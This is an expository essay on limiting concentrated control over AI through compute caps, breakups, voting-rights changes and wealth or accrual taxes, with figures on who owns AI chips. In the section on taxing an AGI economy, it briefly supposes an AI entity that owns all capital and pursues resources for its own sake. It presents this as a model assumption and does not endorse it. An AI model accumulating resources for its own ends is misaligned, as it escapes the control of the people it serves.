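# Limiting concentrated power that never becomes taxable income: compute, model weights and voting control

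## What it means to hold power without taxable income

Control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a few kinds of property: the data centres that train and run AI models, the files that make up the models, and the shares whose votes decide who runs the companies. A person or firm can hold a lot of this property while earning little taxable income. A government that wants to restrict such power can instead use direct limits, which act on the control itself, for example by breaking up a company or capping what it may hold. Proposals for direct limits come from antitrust law, public-utility regulation, company law and, in one unusual form, tax law. Each gives some power to whoever enforces it, usually a state.

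SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded, for example, bought xAI, the developer of the AI model Grok, in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public that spring. The combined business lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports an accumulated deficit of $41.3 billion and states that the company does not plan to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. The company is issuing new shares for the offering, so Musk can take it public without selling any of his own. His pay for 2025 was $54,080, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Yet he holds 85.1% of the votes and is both chief executive and chairman, which gives him final authority over what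 Grok's developers build.

These losses appear in published accounts. Tax returns follow different rules, so the accounts do not prove that the company's tax bill was zero. Musk also does not always hold on to his shares, and the law professors Fox and Liscow point out in *The Rich’s Real Tax Trick Isn’t ‘Buy, Borrow, Die’* that even the richest founders face much higher tax rates in years when they sell tens of billions of dollars of stock.

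### Why an income tax collects little

Most income tax systems tax a gain only when the owner sells or otherwise disposes of the asset, which tax lawyers call the realisation rule. If a founder paid $1 million for shares that are now worth $50 billion, none of the increase counts as income until the founder sells, and yearly rises and falls in the shares' value don't affect the tax return. Fox and Liscow (2024) acknowledge in *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes* that the rule avoids problems of liquidity and valuation. An owner who has not sold may have no cash to pay the tax, and a private company's shares have no agreed price until somebody buys them. But the rule can leave a very wide gap between the growth in an owner's wealth and the income that is taxed. Fox and Liscow cite reporting by ProPublica that the combined assets of Musk, Jeff Bezos and Warren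 Buffett grew by more than $137 billion from 2014 to 2018, while their income for tax purposes was $5.7 billion, about 4% of the growth.

The company also owes tax, but on its profit, and it may have none in its growth years. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz observe in *Sharing the Algorithm* that technology firms tend to run losses early and earn large profits only once they dominate their markets. The tax then comes after the firm has won its position. A loss in one business can also offset a profit in another if the group files a single return, and the group can carry unused losses forward, within limits, against later profits. In 2025, SpaceX made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on satellite internet and lost $6.4 billion on AI. It expects to invest heavily for several more years before the AI business has sustained positive earnings, even excluding depreciation. Tax law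 also often lets owners deduct the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out. This deduction is large for companies that fill data centres with chips, and it can give a business that is profitable on its books a loss for tax purposes.

Once profits arrive, the company can keep them. It owes corporate tax on them, but its shareholders owe no personal tax until it pays a dividend or they sell their shares. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns and found that their private corporations pay out less than 10% of profits as dividends. Taxable personal income was a third of economic income for roughly the richest 100, compared with two thirds for the whole population. Economic income includes people's share of company profits, whether or not the companies pay them out. *Personal Holding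 Companies, Tax Progressivity, and Inequality* (Ring, Seim and Zucman, 2026) found that people in the top 0.1% in Sweden and Norway also keep about half of their income in personal holding companies.

Rich owners still pay tax. Balkir and colleagues put the total tax rate of the top 400 at about 24% of economic income in 2018–2020, including about 9 points from the corporate tax. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that such estimates use flawed methods and that US taxes remain highly progressive. This dispute is about average rates across a group of rich people. Whichever side is right, a founder with unsold shares in a loss-making company owes little income tax on that holding.

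A founder can pay for a house without selling shares by borrowing against them. The bank takes some of the shares as security, but the founder still owns them and keeps their votes. The loan is not income, because the founder has to repay it. Musk borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX and $500 million from banks against stock that had risen in value. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, borrowed against his stock to buy a Hawaiian island, according to Fox and Liscow in Tax Notes. If the owner holds the shares until death, US law resets their cost for tax purposes to their value on that day (the "step-up in basis"). The heirs can then sell enough to repay the loan without paying income tax on the gain from before the death. The estate tax recovers only a little of this lost revenue. Balkir and colleagues estimate that members of the Forbes 400 who died married paid 0.8% of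 their wealth in estate tax, and those who died single paid 7%.

The richest 1% of Americans borrow little compared with their untaxed gains, although popular accounts treat borrowing against assets, or "buy, borrow, die", as their main way of avoiding tax. Fox and Liscow used two decades of a US Federal Reserve household survey and found that the richest 1% annually borrow only 1–2% of their economic income, a measure that includes unsold gains. Their new unsold gains are 20 to 40 times larger than their borrowing. Most of them have more taxable income than they spend, so they don't need to borrow and simply hold on to their assets. The borrowing figures exclude the Forbes 400 because data were lacking, and that group likely includes the founders of the largest AI companies. The finding still matters for reform, because a tax on loans against shares would reach only a small part of the untaxed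 gain and would not affect an owner who neither sells nor borrows.

Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low rates and broad tax bases, think the problem is mostly one of timing. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) concede that the value of AI companies' stock does not reflect taxable profits yet, but note that investors who sell will owe tax on their gains and that data centre owners already pay property tax. This argument is fairly strong on revenue but weaker on power, because the founder runs the company in the meantime, and under the step-up the gains may never be subject to income tax.

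### Cash-flow rights and control rights

A share combines cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are the claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if somebody buys it. Control rights are the power to decide what a company or an asset does, through votes, board seats, vetoes or physical possession. In a company with one vote per share, a shareholder entitled to a tenth of the profits also has a tenth of the votes.

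Dual-class shares separate voting control from the right to profits. If a founder holds a fraction *x* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founder has 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes. That reaches one half when *x* is 1/11, so a founder with just over 9% of the profits can outvote all the other shareholders together. The gap is smaller at SpaceX, where Musk has 85.1% of the votes with roughly half of the shares, based on the share counts in its filing and the holdings that investingLive (2026) reported.

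Income taxes apply to cash flows. A 30% tax on dividends reduces what the owner receives but leaves them with the same number of votes, unless they have to sell voting shares to pay it.

### Compute, weights and votes

Three holdings matter most for control over AI.

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Its owner can build a model, run many copies of it, and rent the capacity to others or refuse to. SpaceX had about one gigawatt of compute in March 2026 and has a contract, worth $1.25 billion a month according to Axios, to supply compute to Anthropic, which competes with xAI. The payments are revenue, some of which may eventually be taxed. The power to decide whether a competitor gets the chips also has value, but it isn't reported on a tax return.

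Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, retrain it to behave differently or pass it on. Unlike a building full of chips, weights can be copied for almost nothing compared with the cost of training them, and if someone steals a company's weights, the company still has its own copy. A company that trains a model and uses it only in-house has made no sale for an income tax to apply to, however capable the model is.

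Voting control gives indirect power over compute and model weights. Shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the executives decide which models to train and whom to serve. Someone who controls the votes doesn't need direct access to the chips or weights, because the people who have that access can lose their jobs.

These holdings can belong to different owners. Anthropic has its own models but rents compute from SpaceX, which has the chips but no claim to Anthropic's weights. Writing about public ownership, Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly note that owners of servers have different means of control from owners of algorithms. A limit on one holding may therefore have no effect on another.

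### The direct limits

| Direct limit | Power it touches | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Break up a company (including structural separation, a ban on owning both an essential input and a business that competes with its customers) or force it to license its technology | Compute and weights under one owner | Antitrust agencies and courts; the firms that receive the assets or licences |
| Impose a duty to serve (a neutrality rule: similar terms for similar customers, competitors included) | The compute owner's power to refuse or favour | The regulator who judges which terms are similar; the customers |
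| Cap holdings (a compute cap) | The amount or share of compute one owner has | The agency that counts chips and grants exceptions; owners below the cap |
| Restrict or spread weights | Possession of a leading model | If restricted, the licensing agency and approved holders; if spread, anyone with enough compute |
| Change voting rights | Votes beyond the founder's share of the profits | Other shareholders, often large investment funds |
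| Give the state a veto (a golden share) | The final say on listed decisions | The government of the day |
| Transfer voting shares to the public (an equity tax, which a company pays in new shares) | Votes and cash-flow rights together | Whoever directs the public fund's votes |

The power an enforcer gains depends a good deal on how much judgement the rule allows. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several ways to slow AI development on this basis. A rule that fixes the percentage of compute for each use applies to every leading company alike, so an official cannot easily turn it against one of them. A rule based on an assessor's estimate of each company's risk could target that risk more precisely, but a government could also more easily abuse it to punish a particular firm. Public ownership raises a similar issue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that an equity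 tax creates a danger of corruption, but argue that the danger is far greater when a government invests in chosen companies than when it holds a small stake in every company in the sector.

### Why the evidence comes in different kinds

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have capped the amount of AI compute that a company may own. The closest rules in force are export controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 that restricts the supply of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule applies according to where the chips go, so it does not limit how many an American company can accumulate at home.

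The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, comes closer to a cap. It would allow CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, to require companies to stay within limits on the inputs to frontier models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Compute is presumably one of those inputs, but the limits would apply to what a company uses to develop a model, so it could still own as many chips as before. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

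Other proposals also concern how compute is used. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that leading companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Somebody would have to check how companies used their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular disclosures and outside audits. They argue that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. No audits have yet been carried out under the scheme.

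The evidence on compute caps is mostly measurement and feasibility work. Researchers can estimate how many chips each owner has, and so whether a given cap would constrain anyone, but these estimates don't show how the owners would respond. Engineers can show that a meter or an audit could work, but not whether an agency would run it honestly.

Some of the other limits have been tried in other industries. Historians and economists can trace what happened after courts broke up a telephone company or forced a firm to license its patents, and regulators' files show how utilities behaved under a duty to serve. These cases are hard to apply to AI because a model's weights, unlike a telephone line, can be carried away on a drive. Evidence about votes and golden shares is easier to find, since companies publish their voting structures and governments have used vetoes, but it mostly shows who could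 have made a decision and only occasionally who did.

Formal theory has a narrower use: working out what a tax or a limit would do under certain assumptions. Legal analysis matters most for limits that nobody has tried. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to challenge an equity tax as an unconstitutional taking of property, and if a court classed it as eminent domain, the government would have to pay fair market value for the shares. A lawyer can assess the odds of that suit, but case law will not settle whether a public fund would use its votes well.

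## Why taxes can leave control in place

Economists usually judge a tax by how much revenue it raises and how much useful activity it discourages. A tax can do well on both counts and still leave one person in charge of most of a country's data centres. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how a government should raise money once machines can do nearly all economically valuable work. They treat taxes as a source of revenue and set aside their use to steer what companies do, so their framework shows fairly clearly how a tax policy can be good without limiting who controls AI.

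### Taxing an economy that runs on AI

In the first of the framework's two stages, labour loses most of its role in production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Wage taxes, which fund most rich countries today, then raise much less revenue. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when the tax rises. If ε is one half, the maximum is 50% of output when labour earns two thirds of all income, and under 10% when labour earns a tenth. Consumption taxes would become the main source of revenue.

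A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on the capital that people start with, provided that the government saves and invests some of the levy. In an economy where nobody earns wages any more, a 100% consumption tax, which doubles the price of everything, leaves people consuming exactly as much as if the state had taken half of all capital on the first day. But the levy gives the state half of the data centres, while the consumption tax leaves all of them with their original owners, who pay only as they spend. The equivalence covers only what people consume and what the state collects, neither of which depends on who runs the data centres.

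By the same reasoning, if there are no wages and the tax rate has no upper limit, a very high consumption tax can bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government likes without discouraging saving. One person could still own all the chips in that economy and decide what to train on them. Korinek and Lockwood note that evasion and administrative costs would keep a real government's consumption tax well below that level, and that some tax on capital income then becomes worthwhile.

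In the second stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI) also uses a growing share of resources, for example to build more infrastructure, and a tax on human consumption doesn't cover that share. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital. It spends part of its resources on its own purposes and reinvests the rest, so capital would grow by a factor *G* each year without a tax. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of the capital after growth, and people consume it. If capital is *K* this year, people consume τ*GK* and next year's capital is (1 − τ)*GK*.

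A higher tax rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax in every later year. Suppose people value consumption by its logarithm and give next year's consumption a weight β relative to this year's. Apart from constants, the total value of a tax rate τ is then ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)², which is highest when τ = 1 − β. Economists often put β at about 0.96, so the best rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. The AI's productivity and goals don't affect this result. The tax applies to surviving capital as well as new output, so in practice it works like a wealth tax.

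The 4% figure assumes logarithmic utility. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years than that implies, fast growth is a reason to tax more now, since future generations will be rich anyway. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, where capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best tax rate is then about 11%.

The model assumes from the start that the AI entity owns all the capital and makes all the spending and investment decisions. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that this could happen if a few owners of AI already consume as much as they want, or if AI systems pursue resources for their own sake. The best tax doesn't change who owns the capital. With growth of 20% before tax, a 4% tax still lets capital grow by about 15% a year, so the entity has about four times as much after ten years. It still owns all of it, because people consume the tax revenue. The model also assumes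 that the government can collect the tax. It leaves out lobbying, evasion and threats, although an owner of the whole capital stock would be well placed to try all of them.

On a more benign reading, a government or non-profit runs the AI for the public's benefit, and the 4% is how much it should pay out each year. Whoever runs the AI still has just as much control as the private owner did.

### Taxing compute: the stock and its use

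A compute tax can fall on the stock of chips or on their use. A tax on the stock charges owners for their chips whether or not the chips are busy. A tax on use charges for what the chips produce, for example for each token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Korinek and Lockwood class a tax on the stock as a capital tax, which would discourage investment, so they mostly reserve it for the second stage and advise exempting AI development from it. They class a tax on use as a consumption tax, as long as it falls only on final consumers, and think it suits the first stage. Governments could collect it through existing sales taxes, with exemptions for business customers.

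The exemptions make sense for raising revenue, because taxing what businesses use in production distorts how they produce, but they don't help limit power. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to train models, 25% to serve businesses and 15% to serve consumers. A tax on final use would apply only to the 15% that serves consumers. If the company stopped selling to the public and kept its best model for itself, it would owe none of this tax.

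A tax on the stock, without the exemption, would also reach the training chips. But a rich owner could pay it and keep the chips. At 4% of value, the tax on $100 billion of compute would be $4 billion a year. The first companies to give up chips would be those that expected to earn the least from them, and these might be smaller rivals rather than the leader. Total investment would probably fall, but the leader's share of it could rise.

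Korinek and Lockwood see more promise in taxing rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to attract investment. In theory, a government could take almost all of a rent, such as the monopoly profits of a dominant AI company, without discouraging investment, although it is hard to tell rents apart from a fair reward for risk. The tax is efficient because it doesn't change the owner's decisions, which also means that an owner who pays it builds the same data centres and keeps the same control over them.

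Existing corporate taxes put even less pressure on an owner of compute. Korinek and Lockwood point out that when a company can deduct both interest and accelerated depreciation, the tax on an investment made with borrowed money can become a subsidy.

### A wealth tax and a founder's votes

A wealth tax comes closer to reducing control, because an owner without enough cash has to sell shares to pay it. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 15 with ten votes each and other investors hold 85 with one vote each, so the founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 63.8%. Now suppose the government introduces a 2% yearly wealth tax. The founder sells 2% of the remaining stake each year to pay it, and each share sold drops to one vote.

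| Years of tax | Founder's shares (of 100) | Founder's votes, at ten per share | Founder's votes, if every share had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 63.8% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 12.3 | 58.3% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 10.0% |
| 25 | 9.1 | 49.9% | 9.1% |

After ten years the founder has given up 18% of the stake but only 5.5 percentage points of the vote, and keeps a majority until year 25. Each share drops from ten votes to one when it is sold, which protects the founder's control by removing nine votes from the total. If buyers kept the ten votes, the founder would have 52.2% of the vote after ten years.

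The founder would lose the majority sooner at a higher rate, in the thirteenth year at 4% (the rate in Korinek and Lockwood's simplest case) and in the tenth at 5%. Income tax on the sales means the founder has to sell more shares. If the shares cost the founder almost nothing and the gain is taxed at 25%, the founder has to sell about 2.7% of the stake each year to pay a 2% wealth tax, which leaves 56.4% of the votes after ten years.

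Founders can also pay the tax without losing votes. A founder who can use dividends, other assets or a bank loan may not need to sell any shares. The company could also give every shareholder one new non-voting share for each share they already own. If both kinds of share traded at the same price, the founder could keep every vote while selling the non-voting shares, which would be half of the stake and enough to pay a tax of 2% a year for 34 years.

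Where the founder does lose votes, the state doesn't gain them. It gets the money, and the influence passes to the other shareholders.

### Taxing gains as they accrue

Many startup investors think that taxes on unsold shares would harm founders much more than this. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said in 2024 that a tax on unrealised gains would make startups completely implausible, and the economist Philippe Aghion, who warned that the French AI company Mistral would have to look for financiers to pay its taxes. If they are right, such taxes would reduce founders' control.

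*Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 157,669 American startups and their 248,454 founders to simulate a switch from the realisation rule to an accrual tax, which taxes gains as they arise. Founders' average stake at exit, when investors buy the company or it goes public, would fall from 36% to 27%, a cut of 25%. A 2% yearly wealth tax would have a similar effect. This roughly fits the arithmetic above, since the startups in the study exit at a rate of 6.2% a year, or after about 16 years on average, and selling 2% of a stake every year for 16 years uses up 28% of it.

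Founders rarely have the cash to pay an accrual tax, so in the model, venture investors supply it in return for more shares. Suppose investors put $20 million into a startup worth $80 million before the deal. Without the tax, the founder keeps 80% of a company now worth $100 million. With a 25% accrual tax, the founder owes $20 million on the $80 million gain, sells the investors another $20 million of shares and keeps 60%. The company's valuation is the same either way because the extra shares carry the same risk and return as the others.

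The effect builds up when the company keeps growing. If the company with 100 shares doubles in value every year, half of the founder's stake is new gain each year, and a 25% accrual tax takes an eighth of the stake. After four years the founder has 8.8 shares and 49.1% of the votes. The 2% wealth tax would take 25 years to cause the same loss. In the simulations by Azevedo and colleagues, too, the most successful founders lose the most. The payoff at the top percentile falls from $661 million to $140 million, while the average falls only from $5.6 million to $4.7 million.

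So an accrual tax could quickly end a founder's majority at a very fast-growing company, the kind that matters most here. But the study measures ownership, not votes. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that founders could issue non-voting shares to retain control, but leave this out of their model. Even with ordinary dual-class shares, where each founder share carries ten votes and every other share carries one, a fall in the founders' ownership from 36% to 27% would cut their share of the votes only from 84.9% to 78.7%. The main estimates also assume that investors would write the same contracts as before, and they have little bearing on founders whose companies went public years ago.

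### California's attempt to tax votes

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, the 2026 Billionaire Tax Act, which could have counted shareholder votes directly. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of residents with at least $1 billion, excluding directly owned real estate. In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, an unexpected one-time levy on existing capital is better in principle than a yearly tax on its normal return, since owners can't avoid it by investing less. They set the idea aside as impractical because owners could object that it is expropriation, and a government that has imposed one such levy might impose another.

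The measure would normally value publicly traded assets at their market price. For most other business interests, the state would multiply the company's value by the percentage the taxpayer owned. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, if an interest carried votes or other direct control, the state would presume that this percentage was at least as high as the taxpayer's share of that control. The company's value would be its book value plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit, but normally no less than its valuation in any funding round of the past two years. A private AI company with large losses would therefore still be valued highly if investors had recently funded it at a high valuation.

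Suppose the company with 100 shares is private and has just raised money at a valuation of $100 billion. The founder's 15 shares are worth $15 billion, and a 5% tax on that would be $750 million. Because the founder has 63.8% of the votes, the state would instead presume a stake of $63.8 billion and charge $3.2 billion, about 21% of the shares' actual value. The founder could save $2.4 billion by giving up the extra votes before the valuation date, an incentive that an ordinary wealth tax doesn't create.

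Anyone with clear and convincing evidence that the presumption substantially overstated their stake could submit a certified appraisal instead. The founder, with a right to only 15% of the profits, would seem to have a good case.

People disagreed about whether the rule would apply to founders of listed companies. The Tax Foundation pointed out that founders often hold super-voting shares that they cannot sell to the public, even though the company's other shares trade every day. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13.7% of Meta but has 61% of the votes, according to OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*. Opponents argued that the state could tax him on his share of the votes instead of his share of the company, which would cost him about 22% of his stake if the company's valuation stayed the same. The columnist Justin Fox (2026), in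 *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, likewise thought that several prominent billionaires, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, might face a rate far above 5%. The text could also be read more mildly, because it lets the state's tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board, treat any asset with a readily ascertainable value as publicly traded.

The agency's choice between the two readings could have changed a tax bill by a factor of four, which would have given the agency a good deal of power over individual founders. The measure would also have exempted it from the usual rulemaking procedure until 2028 and given it ten years to demand unpaid tax. Founders could have appealed, but the uncertainty alone might have made some of them wary of offending the state.

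The tax would have let founders with few liquid assets keep their votes. A person whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could have put some of their other assets into a deferral account and paid the 5% only as they took value out. A founder who took nothing out would not have had to sell the shares in the account.

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a 5% tax on billionaires. The Associated Press called the result on November 9, with 83% of the votes counted and 53.8% against, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, and the healthcare union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) note in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters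 sent mixed signals with ballot measures* that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, which tends to miss founders who don't sell their shares. Because Proposition 40 never took effect, there is no evidence from it about whether founders would have given up voting control to reduce their tax, or how courts would have interpreted the rule.

### Domination and ownership

Whether it matters that founders keep control after they are taxed depends on what is wrong with their having it. If the problem is that they are much richer than everyone else, the state can tax them and share out the money. But political philosophers have given other reasons to worry about such control.

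Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, without having to take the other's interests into account, even if they never use this power. For example, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree on Pettit's view, because the slave lives at the master's mercy and has good reason to flatter him.

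A company that rents its compute from a competitor is in a somewhat similar position if it has no other supplier. Even after years of reliable supply, the company may hesitate to criticise the competitor in public. A tax on the competitor's profits would not change their relationship, but an enforceable duty to keep supplying the company would.

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, two critics of Pettit, reply that power reduces other people's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a nearby community but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. His neighbours seem to have lost almost no freedom. If Kramer and Carter are right, a founder's character and incentives matter a great deal, and a large block of votes is not alarming in itself. The objection is less persuasive for companies, because a founder's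 votes can pass to an heir or a buyer with different intentions.

Pettit applies the same test to governments. He distinguishes *dominium*, the domination of some private persons by others, from *imperium*, domination by the state. A state strong enough to restrain a founder can itself dominate people, unless citizens have effective control over what it does. A direct limit on AI companies therefore doesn't increase freedom if it gives the same unchecked power to an official.

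John Rawls was more concerned with how widely ownership is spread. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he compares welfare-state capitalism with a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. Under welfare-state capitalism, a small class can own nearly all the productive assets, while the state redistributes income to people who end up with too little. In a property-owning democracy, laws spread capital and education widely from the start, so that a small group can't control the economy and, through it, politics. Rawls wanted citizens with similar abilities and motivation to have roughly equal chances of political influence whatever their wealth. The campaign money in California illustrates his worry, although the spending may not have decided the vote.

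In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed taxing gifts and inheritances to gradually break up concentrations of wealth and power, not to raise revenue. For revenue, he thought a proportional tax on spending might be best, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for the first stage. But even if taxes spread share ownership widely, they might not disperse power at a company with dual-class shares, which can have millions of shareholders and still be controlled by one person.

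### The case for leaving control alone

One argument for leaving founders in control is that they can plan for the long term. A founder with secure votes can spend ten years on research that earns nothing at first, or delay the release of a risky model while other shareholders want the revenue. Ownership may also make founders work harder. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that, if founders put in less effort when they own less, a full accrual tax would lower the value of startups at exit by 21% on average. But founders with secure votes can also pursue bad plans, and only studies of how dual-class companies perform can show whether good or bad plans are more common.

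Competition may also restrain a founder better than the state can. If customers can easily move to another supplier, the founder has little power over them, even on Pettit's definition. A tax that discourages new companies could therefore entrench existing ones. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a 2% wealth tax would reduce the number of people who become founders by 7%. An accrual tax would reduce it by 38% if founders could only deduct their losses from later gains, but would increase it by 12% if losses were fully refunded. About 88% of founders in the data get nothing at exit, so many would accept a smaller payoff if they succeed in return for some money back if they fail. The objection therefore applies mainly to wealth taxes and to accrual taxes that treat losses poorly.

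The argument from competition also assumes that new rivals can enter the market. A company that wants to train a leading model needs a lot of compute, which it may have to rent from the companies it hopes to challenge. If AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve most cheaply, few rivals would appear under any tax system.

A last argument extends Bunn and Muresiano's point about timing by holding that the state can collect its money later without losing value. Suppose a founder has $100 of capital that grows by 8% a year, and the state takes 20% of whatever the founder withdraws to spend. If the founder withdraws everything now, the state gets $20. If the founder waits ten years, the state gets $43, which at 8% interest is worth the same $20 today. The argument works for a tax on spending, but less well for the US income tax, because of the step-up at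 death.

Deferring a tax does more harm when the concern is power, because interest paid later can't make up for ten years of the founder's decisions. A founder who cares more about running the company than about spending the money may never withdraw it.

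## Measurements of who owns AI compute

A government can't limit how much compute one owner holds without knowing who holds it. Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so the most detailed public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its ownership estimates run to the end of 2025. In September 2026 it added estimates of how much compute the leading AI developers use, which give a rather different picture of who is powerful.

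### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI compute from chip sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and draws on earnings reports, other company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI divides the revenue from a chip by its average price to get a rough number of chips, then assigns them to owners. It assigns Google's TPU chips to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

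Nvidia's chips make up about two thirds of the total and are harder to assign to owners, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through firms that assemble servers. Nvidia said several times in 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, but did not give each provider's share. Epoch AI takes those shares from analysts. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia's chip counts for 2024 imply about 18%. Since data-centre products bring in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is about 21%.

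Epoch AI checks these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling share of Meta's investment just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also accounts for hyperscalers paying 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, which means each dollar buys them 3–6% more chips than the average price implies.

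Newer chips do far more work than older ones, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion works best for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed. When a company runs a finished model, the speed of the chip's memory matters more. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

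### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from its TPUs. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had about 850,000 H100 equivalents, and xAI had about 550,000.

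Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers. This excludes chips that they rented abroad or smuggled in. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the chips were a typical recent mix, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the two estimates may not cover the same period.

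These shares are going out of date quickly. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If that pace held through 2026, about 70% of the capacity in place at the end of the year arrived after Epoch AI's ownership figures stop. The list of owners may also have changed. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own outright, and Epoch AI expected it to take 10–20% of Google's 2026 production.

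### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of the compute they used in 2025, mostly from hyperscalers. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI counts these chips as Oracle's.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute use from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, including power for the rest of the server, or enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to equal about 1,200 H100s. Assuming a likely mix of the two, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million, so the estimate seems fairly reliable, though the two methods differ by about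 30% for the end of 2024.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but a chip can take months to install. If the delay averages three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it averages six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had nearly 15%.

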